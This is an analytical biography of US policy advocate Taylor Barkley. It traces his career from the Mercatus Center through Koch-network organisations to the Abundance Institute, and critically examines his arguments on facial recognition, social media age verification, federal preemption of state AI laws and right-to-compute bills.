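# Taylor Barkley: a career in technology policy, from the Mercatus Center to the Abundance Institute

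## Education and early jobs in free-market technology policy, to 2021

Taylor Barkley is an American policy advocate who argues for light regulation of artificial intelligence, mostly before state legislatures and Congress. His name may come up in debates over the "right to compute", a legal presumption that people may own and use computing tools for lawful purposes unless government shows a compelling, narrow reason to restrict them. Thierer (2025), in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*, urged a House subcommittee to override much state AI law and suggested that states consider right-to-compute bills. He cited two items on the latter point, one of them a March 2025 newspaper article by Barkley. By mid-2025 Barkley was director of public policy at the Abundance Institute, according to *Taylor Barkley*, a speaker page from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation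 (ITIF).

Barkley has a degree in history and political science, and for most of the decade after it he held outreach, government affairs and programme jobs at think tanks. His employers all favoured free markets. Two of them, the Charles Koch Institute and Stand Together, belong to the Koch network, the group of foundations and advocacy groups that the businessman Charles Koch founded or funds. The network also funds outside researchers.

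Much of this work rests on permissionless innovation, the view that law should allow new technologies by default and deal with harms when they appear. Adam Thierer developed it into a general rule for technology policy at the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University in Virginia, where Barkley held his first policy jobs. The doctrine mostly concerns the burden of proof. It requires people who want a restriction to show harm, whereas a precautionary rule requires inventors to show that a product is safe before they sell it. In his 2025 testimony, Thierer contrasted Europe's "regulate-first" approach with America's "try-first" approach. The obvious objection is that some harms are too large, or too hard to undo, to wait for.

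### Mercatus and the Competitive Enterprise Institute

Barkley comes from southern California and earned his BA in 2009 at Taylor University in Upland, Indiana. The biography at the end of Chilson and Barkley (2020), a draft paper on facial recognition that he wrote with a colleague, has the most complete dates for his career after college. It has no entry for the two years after his degree. He was a program associate for academic student programs at Mercatus from 2011 to 2012, then its assistant director of outreach for technology policy until 2017.

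His published biographies do not describe his duties at Mercatus, but outreach at a research centre generally means presenting its scholars' work to legislators, their staff and journalists. In February 2017 he took a clearly similar job as government affairs manager at the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington. According to the Institute's staff page, he built relationships with lawmakers and agency staff, looked for opportunities to advance the Institute's policies on Capitol Hill, and ran briefings and other events for officials and regulators. This is lobbying work, although the page uses the word "educate".

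According to Lawfare's *Canyon Brimhall*, Brimhall also went from technology outreach at Mercatus to a job as government affairs manager at the Competitive Enterprise Institute, and then to the R Street Institute, where Thierer now works.

In 2017 Barkley also co-wrote a book, *Called to Freedom: Why You Can Be Christian and Libertarian*. Libertarians want government to leave people as free as possible. He continued to write about religion. The SXSW festival's biography, *Taylor Barkley*, mentions articles on spirituality and technology for two Christian organisations, and describes his career to that point as "government affairs and outreach positions".

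### The Charles Koch Institute and Stand Together

Barkley moved to the Charles Koch Institute in Arlington, Virginia, in 2018 as program officer for technology and innovation. Program officers at grantmaking organizations usually find projects to fund and then monitor them. According to an undated conference biography, *Taylor Barkley*, he handled policy and research where culture, technology and innovation meet, along with "state-based technology policy projects and partners". The state work is relevant to his later career because much of the fight over AI law has taken place in state legislatures. The biography that Chilson and Barkley attached to their draft already listed AI among his research interests, alongside automation, the future of work and the effects of social media.

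He then became director of technology and innovation at Stand Together and Stand Together Trust. His ITIF biography gives this title but no dates or duties. It omits the Charles Koch Institute and lists Stand Together directly after the Competitive Enterprise Institute, so the change may have been more a promotion within one group of organisations than a move between employers. His co-author Neil Chilson held similar titles at the Charles Koch Institute and Stand Together at the same time. In December 2021 Barkley still signed his work as a member of the Charles Koch Institute.

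### "The Two Faces of Facial Recognition Technology"

That work was an article in *IEEE Technology and Society Magazine*, published by the main professional body for electrical engineers. Barkley wrote it with Chilson, a lawyer and computer scientist who had been acting chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. It appears to be Barkley's earliest substantial work on an AI technology.

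The magazine ran the article in a special issue on soft law for AI. The introduction, *Ideas on Optimizing the Future Soft Law Governance of AI* (2021), explains that the papers came from a project that the Charles Koch Foundation funded and Arizona State University ran, and that the first workshop took place in Washington in January 2020. The grant was $460,000 for September 2019 to June 2022, according to Arizona State University's *Advancing Soft Law Governance for Artificial Intelligence*. The university wrote in ASU News' *ASU experts produce special Jurimetrics issue on soft law* (2021) that the project's purpose was for scholars to study soft law as an alternative to traditional regulation, which "can hinder innovation and quickly become outdated".

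So one Koch organisation funded the project and another paid the two authors' salaries. This doesn't refute their argument, but it does mean that the project started from a favourable view of soft law, and that the half of the article supporting that view deserves closer scrutiny.

**Hard law and soft law.** *The Two Faces of Facial Recognition Technology* (Chilson and Barkley, 2021) defines hard law as legislation and court decisions that government enforces. Its examples are the right to sue over intrusion and the publication of private facts, which American courts developed when portable cameras became popular, and the wiretapping laws that legislatures passed after the telephone came. Its definition of soft law comes from the law professor Gary Marchant, who had made the case for soft law in *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Soft law covers frameworks that "set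 forth substantive expectations but are not directly enforceable by government," such as professional guidelines, private standards, codes of conduct and best practices.

Chilson and Barkley think soft law works best where a technology changes fast, where nobody can yet tell its benefits and risks, and where it has many uses across many industries. A code of conduct needs no legislative procedure, it can cross state borders, and several codes can compete. They concede a fair amount on the other side:

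- Soft law skips the procedures of lawmaking, and so loses transparency and leaves people out.
- It is often non-binding, which creates uncertainty and can leave the people it was meant to protect without redress.
- It may not work, and the public may not believe in it.

They draw a test from this: soft law may be the wrong approach when a technology has narrow uses, its benefits and risks are easier to assess, and abuse would be serious and likely.

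The paper uses what it calls a descriptive benefit-cost analysis. It treats commercial and government uses of facial recognition separately, and for each it considers the likely effects of new soft law or new hard law. The analysis is descriptive in that it sets out benefits, costs and cases and then reaches a judgment, without assigning money values or computing totals. The paper tentatively prefers soft law for commercial uses and concludes more firmly that many government uses need more hard law.

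The term "facial recognition" loosely covers three techniques, which Chilson and Barkley distinguish because each needs different data and allows different abuses. Facial detection finds a face in a picture, as when a phone app puts rabbit ears on someone. Facial verification checks whether two pictures show the same person, which is how an iPhone unlocks. Facial identification, which causes most of the worry, searches a large collection of pictures for the best match to one face.

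They list convenience, shop security and police work as benefits, and cite a case in which New York police credited the technology with the arrest of an accused rapist within 24 hours of his first attack. The drawbacks they list are privacy and bias. A detective could always follow someone across a city, but software makes this easy, and therefore frequent. Some systems are less accurate on black faces, and in Detroit a false match led police to arrest an innocent man.

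Chilson and Barkley's main example against hard law for commercial uses of face recognition is the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008. The act requires a company to get a customer's written consent before it collects a scan of the face, and individuals can sue for up to $5,000 per violation. Because of the act, they write, Sony does not sell its robot dog Aibo in Illinois, and Google switches off face recognition in its home cameras there. In January 2019 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled in *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* that plaintiffs need not show actual harm, and by the end of June lawyers had filed 151 new class actions, about one a day. Chilson and Barkley find no evidence that the act has improved the lives of people in Illinois. Their sources on the act include a 2019 essay by Christopher Koopman, later a colleague of Barkley's.

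The evidence from Illinois is weaker than it looks. Many of the lawsuits concerned fingerprint clocks at workplaces, so they are weak evidence about facial recognition. The drawbacks of a consent rule are also much easier to see than its benefits. Anyone can notice that a shop has no robot dogs, but the benefits would be largely scans that companies decided not to make, which nobody counts. The published text partly acknowledges this. It concedes that Illinois does not prove that every hard law would turn out the same way, and presents the state as a warning.

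For commerce, they want a mixture of social norms, restraint by companies, public education, labels in shops, voluntary standards, private certification and public pressure. Certification is the most concrete of these ideas. UL, a private company, stress-tests toasters and other consumer goods and puts its mark on those that pass. A similar body could test face recognition systems for bias before anyone installs them.

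Chilson and Barkley's example of public pressure is the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, which used cameras in 200 stores to match customers against pictures of criminal suspects and dropped the system after reporters uncovered it. They count this as a success for soft law. It could as easily support the opposite case, since Rite Aid had not publicised the system and faced no pressure until the reporters found it. Chilson and Barkley admit that norms work slowly and that no one in particular is responsible for them. In the final version they also acknowledge that a federal agency tried from 2013 to 2016 to get industry and privacy advocates to agree on best practices for commercial face recognition, but the process ended in a split.

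They want government to enforce existing statutes on discrimination and privacy, which apply whatever the technology, but they object to new statutes written specifically for face recognition. Their case therefore depends largely on the existing statutes covering the harms in question, which the article asserts more than it demonstrates.

Chilson and Barkley want binding rules for government uses of face recognition, for three reasons. First, soft law does not constrain the government. If a company falsely claims to follow an industry code, the FTC can sue it for deception, but that law does not cover federal agencies, and they feel little pressure from customers or competitors. Second, hard law usually suffers because legislators cannot foresee how people will use a technology, but this is less of a problem for government uses, since a constitution limits the government's powers and its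 tasks change slowly. Third, commercial soft law depends on binding rules for government. Much of the public's fear of private face recognition is a fear of what government might do with it, and no code of conduct will reassure anyone if the police can buy from a company what the law forbids them to collect.

The argument about buying from companies is the best part of the article because it connects the two halves, giving a person who wants light rules for business a reason to want strict ones for the police. The claim about foresight is weaker. Police tasks may change slowly, but police capabilities change as fast as the cameras and software. The article's own legal discussion supports this point. In *United States v. Jones*, the Supreme Court held that attaching a GPS tracker to a suspect's car was a search under the Fourth Amendment, even though officers may tail a car on public roads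 without a warrant. Face recognition on street cameras could similarly track everyone in the footage, and the article acknowledges that the constitutional limits on this are unclear.

Chilson and Barkley reject the flat bans on government use of face recognition that several cities had passed. They argue that a ban also blocks compelling uses, and that if a tragedy leads a city to repeal its ban, the city will have no tested alternative. They prefer a bill by Senators Chris Coons, a Democrat, and Mike Lee, a Republican. It would require federal agents to get a warrant before using face recognition to track a person for more than 72 hours, but not before using it for a single identification. In the published article, they also accept that hard limits on sales to some foreign governments may be right.

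*Guest Editors' Introduction* (2021) described the proposal as a two-tiered strategy and grouped it with the special issue's other contributions in which hard and soft law work together. The proposal criticized existing legislation for reversing the tiers, again citing Illinois, whose act binds companies but exempts state and local government. The draft applied this criticism to "most" facial recognition legislation, but by December 2021 the wording had been softened to "occasionally".

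## The Center for Growth and Opportunity and the founding of the Abundance Institute, to 2024

Barkley next worked as director of technology and innovation at the Center for Growth and Opportunity, a free-market research centre at Utah State University in Logan. His published biographies don't say when he started, but it was probably in 2022, or in the first weeks of 2023 at the latest. He still signed his work as a member of the Charles Koch Institute in December 2021, he held the Stand Together job before this one, and the Center published a post of his on 1 February 2023.

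### The Center at Utah State University

The Center was founded in 2017 and belongs to the university's Jon M. Huntsman School of Business, according to its *About* page. It trains students, does research with scholars elsewhere and publicises the results. The Charles Koch Foundation and the Huntsman Foundation jointly donated the founding money, according to InfluenceWatch, an online guide to advocacy groups. In 2020 the Center worked mainly on technology, the environment and immigration. As one would expect from its donors, it favoured lower tax rates, less regulated electricity markets and auctions to decide who may immigrate.

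The Center's board in 2020 included Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics, and Derek Johnson, the executive director of the Charles Koch Institute. Barkley was working at the institute at the time and later moved to the Center, at Utah State.

According to the Center's staff page, *Taylor Barkley*, he managed the research agenda and strategy for technology and innovation and "represented" that portfolio, meaning he spoke for it in public. The page lists *Scientific American*, *USA Today* and Fox Business among the outlets that published him or featured him as a commentator. The Center kept an office in Washington.

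### The case against age verification

His best-documented work there concerns teenagers and social media. In early 2023, legislators introduced bills to ban minors from social media in Texas and to require parental consent in Utah. The bills required websites to verify their users' ages.

Barkley (2023), in *Poll*, criticized that duty and mostly did not address whether social media harms teenagers. A site can't tell which users are under 18 without checking everyone, so a rule about teenagers requires identity checks for every adult user in the state. As he described the bills, users would have to produce a passport, a driver's license or a birth certificate. The Texas bill also called for a photograph of the user holding the license.

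His evidence was a survey that the Center had run with the polling firm YouGov. Two in three Americans said they were not comfortable sharing an identity document with social media companies to verify their age, and one in ten were unsure. Seven in ten were uncomfortable sharing their child's documents. The figures for biometric checks, such as face scans and fingerprints, were about the same. People aged 18 to 44 minded slightly less than older people, but no age group favoured either method.

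Barkley reports these results as rounded fractions, without the sample size or the survey dates, so a reader can't work out the margin of error. The wording is a bigger problem, because the question was whether people were comfortable handing a document to a social media company. Someone can dislike that and still support the law, much as people dislike airport searches and want them to continue. The questions he reports also don't cover a check by a third party that never passes the document on.

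His remaining arguments don't depend on the poll:

- Forcing adults to show identification before they can post may be an unconstitutional burden on speech, and courts have recognised that minors have speech rights too. Age limits on alcohol, tobacco and driving are poor comparisons, he wrote, because nobody has a constitutional right to those things.
- Some teenagers benefit. He cited a young man who had given a talk about how social media was a lifeline for him in middle school.
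- Teenagers would get around the rules. When the drinking age rose to 21, fake identity cards multiplied.

Colleagues of Barkley's examined the Utah bills in more detail in the Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Are Utah's social media bills the path forward?*, which cited his poll figures. They pointed out that expired documents would not count, and that by some estimates up to 11% of people have no valid government identification, with the old and the poor most affected. Companies would also hold a large store of sensitive documents. They wrote that under the bill's definition of social media addiction, which was looser than the one psychiatrists use for gaming, "everyone would probably be addicted".

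They proposed two changes. Utah could write rules that let third parties confirm a user's age without passing on personal details, and it could accept software that estimates age from a face, as Britain and Germany do. The second proposal is hard to reconcile with the Center's own survey, in which people disliked face scans as much as identity documents. They also proposed that private lawsuits should lead only to court orders, not damages. Chilson and Barkley had the same worry about the Illinois biometric law.

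### What supporters of the Utah law argued

Governor Spencer Cox signed both Utah bills on 23 March 2023. Clare Morell of the Ethics and Public Policy Center, a conservative think tank, was the lead author of a 2022 report that partly inspired the bills. She made her case in an interview with the Institute for Family Studies.

Morell started from the harm to teenagers, whose rates of anxiety, depression, self-harm and suicide rose from about 2011, soon after Facebook added the "like" button and as smartphones became common. She follows researchers such as the psychologist Jean Twenge, who think the technology caused the rise because they see no other explanation for the timing. She considers lost sleep a likely mechanism, which is the reason for a provision that shuts minors' accounts from 10:30 pm to 6:30 am. Federal law did little. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 in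 effect set the minimum age at 13, but it applies only when a company actually knows that a user is younger, and children aged eight to twelve were on the sites anyway.

Morell argued on legal grounds that opening an account means accepting terms of service, which are a contract, and that parents have an obvious interest in the contracts their children make. Barkley's colleagues had quoted an analyst at the Libertas Institute, a Utah think tank, who denied that such terms are a contract. Morell also made the comparison with alcohol, tobacco and driving that Barkley had rejected.

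She had a decent answer on privacy. The law left the method of checking ages to the state's commerce department, which had a year to write the rules, and she expected a range of options, including card transactions or a digital identity check by an outside company. Louisiana already used an outside company for pornography sites, and that company tells a site only that a visitor is over 18. This answers much of Barkley's objection, which he had aimed at bills that named government documents, but every adult would still have to prove their age to someone before posting.

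A year later, on 31 May 2024, lawyers filed the post as Exhibit 13 in a federal lawsuit over a newer Utah law on the same subject. The filed copy names Barkley as its author.

### Teenage mental health before social media

With Will Rinehart, a senior research fellow at the Center, Barkley also questioned the claim that social media harms teenagers. The worry at the time came largely from federal survey figures for 2021, in which 42% of high school students reported feeling sad or hopeless almost every day for at least two weeks in a row. According to *Keeping Teens Safe On Social Media* (Longe, 2023), a guide for free-market legislators from the James Madison Institute in Florida, Barkley and Rinehart thought such figures might belong to "a trend" or "a cycle". They pointed to similar declines in mental health in the 1990s and the 2010s, which Longe places "well before the dominance of social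 media".

That is right about the 1990s but doubtful about the 2010s. Morell dates the damage from about 2011, so her side would predict a decline in that decade. The 1990s decline is better evidence because it shows that teenagers' mental health can worsen without social media, but it can't show that social media played no part in the later decline.

Longe uses the finding to argue that laws aimed at the platforms will fail if the causes lie elsewhere. He still recommends age verification for sites with harmful content such as pornography, though he has some constitutional reservations. The free-market side did not reject age checks altogether, and the dispute was largely about how much of the internet they should cover.

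### Signs of a turn towards AI

AI is a minor subject in this work. Barkley's post mentions that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, was testing software from the firm Yoti that estimates a user's age from facial patterns, and he calls such methods experimental for public websites. In an undated podcast that the Center listed as *Will Online Safety Bills Actually Protect Children?*, he discussed energy, online safety bills, and recent polls on how Americans felt about AI and big technology companies. This limited evidence suggests that AI was one of several subjects for him until he changed jobs.

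The turn is easier to see in Chilson, who had also moved to the Center. The Senate Rules Committee's *Biography* of him from that time lists artificial intelligence first among his areas of expertise, ahead of online privacy and antitrust. According to *Neil Chilson*, a page from the Freedom and Progress 2024 conference, he led the Center's work on how different kinds of regulation help or hinder new technology, focusing on competition policy and emerging technologies such as AI.

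### The founding of the Abundance Institute

In 2024 several of the Center's staff left to start the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies and opposes rules it thinks would hold them back. Its LinkedIn page gives only the year of its founding. Barkley had moved there by 30 May. The court's copy of his post, printed from the Center's website that day, already gives his title as "Director of Public Policy".

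Christopher Koopman, the founder and chief executive, explained the move in the University of Utah's *Abundance Institute brings optimistic view to U partnership*. After years of studying technology policy, he asked himself whether he wanted to keep observing problems or start fixing them. Several colleagues moved with him. His model is the World Wide Web of the early 1990s, which grew quickly while government mostly left it alone. This is again the idea of permissionless innovation, but the Institute also campaigns for it. The Center was a university research centre that trained students, whereas the Institute's staff write, make videos, hold events and talk to decision-makers, including at state capitols. That work suits someone with Barkley's background in government affairs.

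The Abundance Institute blames fear for much of what goes wrong in technology policy. A test version of its website lists four tasks: developing talent, supporting a community of optimists and founders, shaping policy before a technology goes mainstream, and moving the public mood from pessimism to optimism. The Institute suggests that the debate about AI would look quite different if better conversations had begun ten years earlier. The university's article mentions old scares that the Institute's outlook draws on, such as claims that bicycles would cause appendicitis and that radio would soften the brain.

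Bicycles and radio were chosen for such a list because the fears about them were silly. People also worried early about tobacco and leaded petrol, and they were right, so the list doesn't show whether the fear about AI is justified.

The same test website names eleven staff. At least five had worked for the Center: Koopman, Barkley, Chilson, the economist Eli Dourado and Parker Jeppesen, who handled external relations there and public affairs at the Institute. A sixth, the economist Richard Evans, had been on the Center's editorial board. Dourado became the Institute's chief economist but has since left. Astera's *Eli Dourado* page lists him as its head of strategic investments.

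Barkley's job covered more than AI from the start. In late 2024 he appeared on the public affairs channel C-SPAN to discuss energy policy and the incoming Trump administration, and the Institute promoted the interview as a case for AI, advanced nuclear power and geothermal power.

### Koopman and Chilson

Koopman trained as a lawyer and went to Washington, where he became a senior research fellow at Mercatus and director of its technology policy programme. Barkley did outreach for technology policy at Mercatus until 2017, so the two very probably worked together, although Koopman's biographies don't date his time there. Dourado had also directed the programme, so at least three of the Institute's early staff had worked in the same small part of Mercatus.

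Koopman moved to Utah in 2018 to help launch the Center and became its executive director. In 2021, Governor Cox appointed him to a four-year term on the state's Personal Privacy Oversight Commission, according to the Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Christopher Koopman*. Two years later, Cox signed the social media bills after Koopman's staff had criticised them on privacy grounds. Barkley worked at the Center while Koopman ran it, and then at the Institute.

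Chilson's career overlaps even more with Barkley's. He was an attorney adviser and then acting chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission before moving to the Charles Koch Institute and Stand Together. He then joined the Center as a senior research fellow and later the Abundance Institute as head of AI policy. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Neil Chilson* gives that sequence, and Barkley worked at all the same organisations after Chilson's government job. At Stand Together, Chilson led technology policy and the related grant-making, according to Stand Together's *Neil Chilson*, so he had worked for a funder before he joined organisations that need funding. The same page credits him as the first known person to file AI-generated comments on behalf of AI bots in a federal rule-making.

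### The University of Utah partnership

The Institute's founders had come from Utah State, but the Institute partnered with the University of Utah. Deseret News' *University of Utah partners with Abundance Institute* (2025) reported the agreement in March 2025. The University of Utah announced that the Institute would get office space on campus and the official name "Abundance Institute at the University of Utah". The partners would advise on barriers that keep new technologies from the market, beginning with AI and energy. Koopman connected AI and energy by noting that permits for a new power plant take five to fifteen years, far too slow to supply the electricity that AI will need.

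The University of Utah wrote that it provides "credibility" to the partnership, along with access to researchers who have run into regulatory obstacles. The Institute remains an independent nonprofit advocacy group, even when legislators hear from it as the "Abundance Institute at the University of Utah".

### The Koch network charge

The Institute shares the word "abundance" with a wider movement that mainly urges Democrats to drop rules that make housing, energy and health care scarce. Axios' *New group plots 2028 "Abundance" agenda* (2026) describes the movement as center-left. Its best-known text, the book *Abundance* by the journalists Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson, came out in March 2025, after the Institute had taken the name. The Institute and the movement do overlap. The Permanent Problem's podcast episode *Abundance and collapse, with Eli Dourado* counts "supply-side progressives",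 "conservative futurists" and "state capacity libertarians" in the movement, and Dourado spoke at the movement's 2024 conference.

That conference prompted the main published criticism. Dylan Gyauch-Lewis of the Revolving Door Project, a left-wing watchdog group, wrote *The Abundance Agenda* (2024) for The American Prospect, a progressive magazine. Gyauch-Lewis argues that abundance is the old programme of deregulation under a new name, and that its backers include the Koch network, the technology industry and oil interests. Stand Together was one of the conference's four sponsors. The article briefly describes the Institute as "closely related" to the Center, with almost all its staff coming from there, and traces the Center to the Koch and Huntsman donation.

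The staff claim is roughly right, since about half of the people on the early list have a documented link to the Center, including nearly everyone in a senior post. The donation is also documented, but it went to the Center in 2017, and the article doesn't identify any Koch money that went to the Institute. LittleSis' *Neil Chilson*, an entry in a watchdog database, calls the Institute "Koch-backed".

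Public funding records can't settle the question, because American charities of this type need not publish their donors' names. Civic Intelligence, a website that compiles charities' tax filings, lists revenue of $7,096,663 and assets of $1,532,853 in the Institute's 2024 filing. If the Institute began the year with nothing, it spent at least $5.5 million, which is a lot for a new organisation with about a dozen staff, so it clearly had at least one wealthy backer early on.

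The best evidence of a continuing tie is that the Institute's LinkedIn page lists Derek Johnson, the former Center board member, whose entry gives his job as executive director of Stand Together Trust and the Charles Koch Institute. The page doesn't give his role at the Institute, and LinkedIn lists board members and advisers alongside employees. Still, a senior Koch executive was on the Center's board and then had some position at its offshoot, which makes Koch funding likely, though the amount could be anything from a small grant to most of the $7 million.

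The Institute doesn't appear to have publicly answered the charge, and the *Prospect* article includes no comment from it. The Revolving Door Project's *Who is Behind the Growing Abundance Movement?* (2025) announced a longer report on the movement's funders the following September.

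## AI policy work at the Abundance Institute, 2024 to 2026

Barkley joined the Abundance Institute as director of public policy and kept that title through 2025. His 2026 articles list his title as Director of Federal Government Affairs, the latest on record. Bryce Chinault, who co-wrote one of them, is Director of State Government Affairs, so the Institute seems to have split a job Barkley had done in both Washington and the state capitols. However, Barkley's 2026 biography still lists both federal and state policy work. He is also a fellow at the Beacon Center, a free-market think tank in Tennessee, according to its *Taylor Barkley, Senior Fellow for Technology and Innovation*.

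His AI work consists mostly of newspaper articles, letters to legislative committees, presentations and panels. He wants fewer laws written specifically for AI, so he asks Congress to stop states from regulating AI and asks states to limit their own power to regulate it.

### Federal preemption and the state AI moratorium

In 2025 Congress considered barring states from enforcing AI-specific laws for ten years, a proposal usually called the state AI moratorium. It was a form of federal preemption, in which federal law overrides state law on the same subject. Longe and Barkley (2025) argued for the moratorium in a *Washington Times* article, *AI Regulation's State-by-State Chaos Shows the Need for Federal Leadership*.

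They wrote that lawmakers in 45 states had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills that year, and that no company could reasonably follow the resulting patchwork of rules. They cited data privacy as a precedent, arguing that companies spend billions of dollars complying with conflicting state laws and pass the cost on to customers, who still don't know what protections they have. They expected AI laws to cost more, since these would cover any business that uses AI and could determine which products get built.

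The count is sound. The Free State Foundation's *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026) also puts the 2025 total above 1,000, and reports over 800 more bills in 44 states and the District of Columbia by March 2026. But these figures count introduced bills, and most bills fail. Companies have to comply only with the ones that pass, so the number is better evidence of legislators' interest than of the burden on business.

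The article makes a second argument that is hard to reconcile with its argument about a patchwork of state laws. Longe and Barkley write that California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on the safety of the largest AI models, would in effect have set national policy because most major AI companies have their headquarters in the state. But if one state sets the rules for everyone, companies face one set of rules instead of fifty. It is fair to object that voters in other states would have no say, but that objection is separate from the one about a patchwork.

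Longe and Barkley respond to the worry about a legal vacuum by arguing that, under the moratorium, states could still use general law to prosecute fraud, discrimination and privacy violations, and could pass new laws that applied regardless of the technology. This argument depends largely on whether general law covers the harm in question. It clearly covers discrimination by a lender using software. It is less clear what general law requires of a company when a 13-year-old forms an intimate attachment to its chatbot, or of a developer whose model could help someone build a weapon but hasn't yet. The 2021 article on facial recognition also relied on existing statutes.

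Longe and Barkley count 260 state legislators, 40 attorneys general and more than 100 organisations that opposed the moratorium. They accuse these opponents of "protecting turf" and treat their unity as proof that Congress must act. This is the weakest part of the article, since officials would also unite against a bad proposal. The legislators and attorneys general objected mainly that Congress would remove state protections and put nothing in their place. Longe and Barkley cite the European Union as a place that doesn't let its members write contradictory AI rules, but the EU got uniform rules by passing a long and detailed AI law, and the moratorium came with no such law.

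Sanders and Schneier (2025), in *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI*, argued more broadly that AI companies' demand for energy was overriding the needs of households, and their demand for data was overriding creators' copyright, while Congress seemed unable to act. They also wrote that AI products were causing mass unemployment, which was an exaggeration in 2025.

House Republicans put the moratorium in their budget bill in May 2025. Senate rules keep non-budget items out of such bills, so Senator Ted Cruz rewrote it to deny states that passed AI laws access to $42 billion in broadband funds. *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI*, an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, describes how Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, joined the Democrat Maria Cantwell to strip out the measure. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on 1 July. The James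 Madison Institute posted Longe and Barkley's article on its website the next day.

President Trump then asked Congress to put preemption in the annual defence bill, but that failed too. On 11 December 2025 he signed an executive order that ties some broadband money to whether a state's laws conflict with the White House's AI plan. The order exempts child safety laws, among others. Reason points out that a president can't create a national framework alone.

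The administration released its proposal for such a framework in March 2026. Marar (2026), in *Guardrails, Not Roadblocks*, favoured a single federal baseline but thought the proposal left important gaps. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would override state AI laws for three years, as Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* called it the best chance yet for significant federal action, though groups representing industry, civil society and labour all opposed it. After the November elections, Barkley's side had an ally in the White House but still no statute, and Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expected members of the new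 Congress to want heavy regulation and the president to be ready to veto it.

### Testimony on Ohio's right to compute bill

Barkley's main cause at the state level is the right to compute. On 27 October 2025 he wrote to the Ohio House Technology and Innovation Committee in favour of H.B. 392, the Ohio Right to Compute Act. His letter, *Support for H.B. 392* (Abundance Institute, 2025), describes the ability to compute as "the modern extension of the freedom to think, build, and create". The surviving file is labelled "draft", so the committee may have received slightly different wording.

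He supported both the bill's limits on government interference with lawful computing and its requirement for risk-management policies where AI controls critical infrastructure. Those policies must be in line with standards from NIST, the US government's standards institute, and ISO, its international counterpart.

Barkley asked for two changes. The more important was a tighter definition of "compelling governmental interest", the ground on which Ohio could still restrict computing. He thought the bill defined it so loosely that a future regulator could justify wide restrictions in the name of safety or convenience. He wanted the definition from Montana's law, "a government interest of the highest order in protecting the public", which applies only where less restrictive means would not be enough. Montana's law also gives examples, including fraud and the protection of minors from harmful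 synthetic content.

Barkley called this a "modest enhancement", but the effect of a law like this depends mostly on the definition. Nearly any AI rule restricts somebody's computing, and courts use the definition to decide which rules to uphold. Montana's definition requires the state to defend each restriction under something close to strict scrutiny, the hardest test American courts apply to legislation, whereas a loose definition would make the act mostly a statement of principle.

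He also asked for a section explaining how citizens and companies could dispute a violation, from informal talks with a regulator to a formal appeal, and what evidence they would need at each stage. The bill had not passed by early 2026.

### The Montana presentation

Two weeks after the Ohio letter, on 12 November 2025, Barkley gave a presentation to a Montana legislative committee. The state had already passed a right to compute act, so his audience was fairly friendly. In his slides, *AI*, Barkley (2025) wrote that the goal of technology policy should be to put "everything on the TV price curve". Televisions have been getting much better and cheaper for decades, while health care and college have become more expensive, and he wants policy to help other goods improve and fall in price as televisions have.

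The slides make a lengthy case for AI's benefits. The main economic figure, from the economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson, is a consumer surplus of at least $97 billion in the United States in 2024. Consumer surplus is the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it. National income figures mostly exclude it when the product is free, as many chatbots are. The estimate is based on how much money people would want in exchange for giving up generative AI tools for one month, which averaged $98. That comes to $1,176 per person a year, so the total implies about 82 million users.

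This is a reasonable way to value a free product, but it has limits as an argument about law. The figure counts only what users gain and leaves out harm to other people. A few enthusiasts who would want thousands of dollars to give it up can also raise the average. And most of the laws Barkley opposes wouldn't take away people's chatbots, so any one of them puts only part of the $97 billion at risk, and he doesn't estimate how much.

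His medical examples include an AI stethoscope that detects three heart conditions in 15 seconds, and a trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot from Dartmouth College, in which symptoms fell 51% among people with depression. The slide leaves out the change in an untreated group, and the 51% means little without it because depression often eases without treatment. For Montana he suggested more ordinary gains, such as office help for small tourism businesses and better health care in rural areas.

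He then listed what good AI policy should do:

- solve an actual problem and stay limited in scope
- protect open source, meaning AI models and software that anyone may download and change
- let the market lead
- oversee government's own AI systems
- support AI education and digital literacy.

Only the first works well as a test for a bill. The fourth comes from the facial recognition article, where Barkley and Chilson wanted binding rules for the police and voluntary ones for shops.

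The laws Barkley told legislators not to copy include New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, and the Nevada and Illinois bans on AI therapy. He also listed the Colorado AI Act of 2024, which covers AI in decisions such as hiring and lending. Colorado had already postponed it. Two others, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, require developers of the most advanced models to publish plans for preventing catastrophes. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended RAISE Act in December 2025, a month after Barkley spoke. California's AB 1064 would have kept AI companions from minors unless the product was "not foreseeably capable" of harming a child, but Governor Gavin Newsom didn't sign it and chose a milder bill, SB 243 (Rogers 2026).

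The list of models to copy begins with the right to compute, marked "DONE in MT!", followed by two Utah laws. SB 149 created a state AI office that can relax rules for companies testing new products, and HB 452 regulates therapy chatbots without banning them. The therapy law is the most useful item on either list because it shows what regulation Barkley accepts when he thinks a problem is real. He also recommended acts against AI-generated child abuse images and intimate deepfakes. Those laws are AI-specific, so his position in practice is less strict than the July article's call for states to write technology-neutral laws.

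### How a right to compute law works

The fullest statement of the idea is an early 2026 explainer for the State Policy Network, an association of free-market think tanks. In it, Barkley and Chinault describe a law that combines the presumption in favour of lawful computing, which covers hardware, software and algorithms, with safeguards for AI in critical infrastructure, such as the systems that manage an electric grid.

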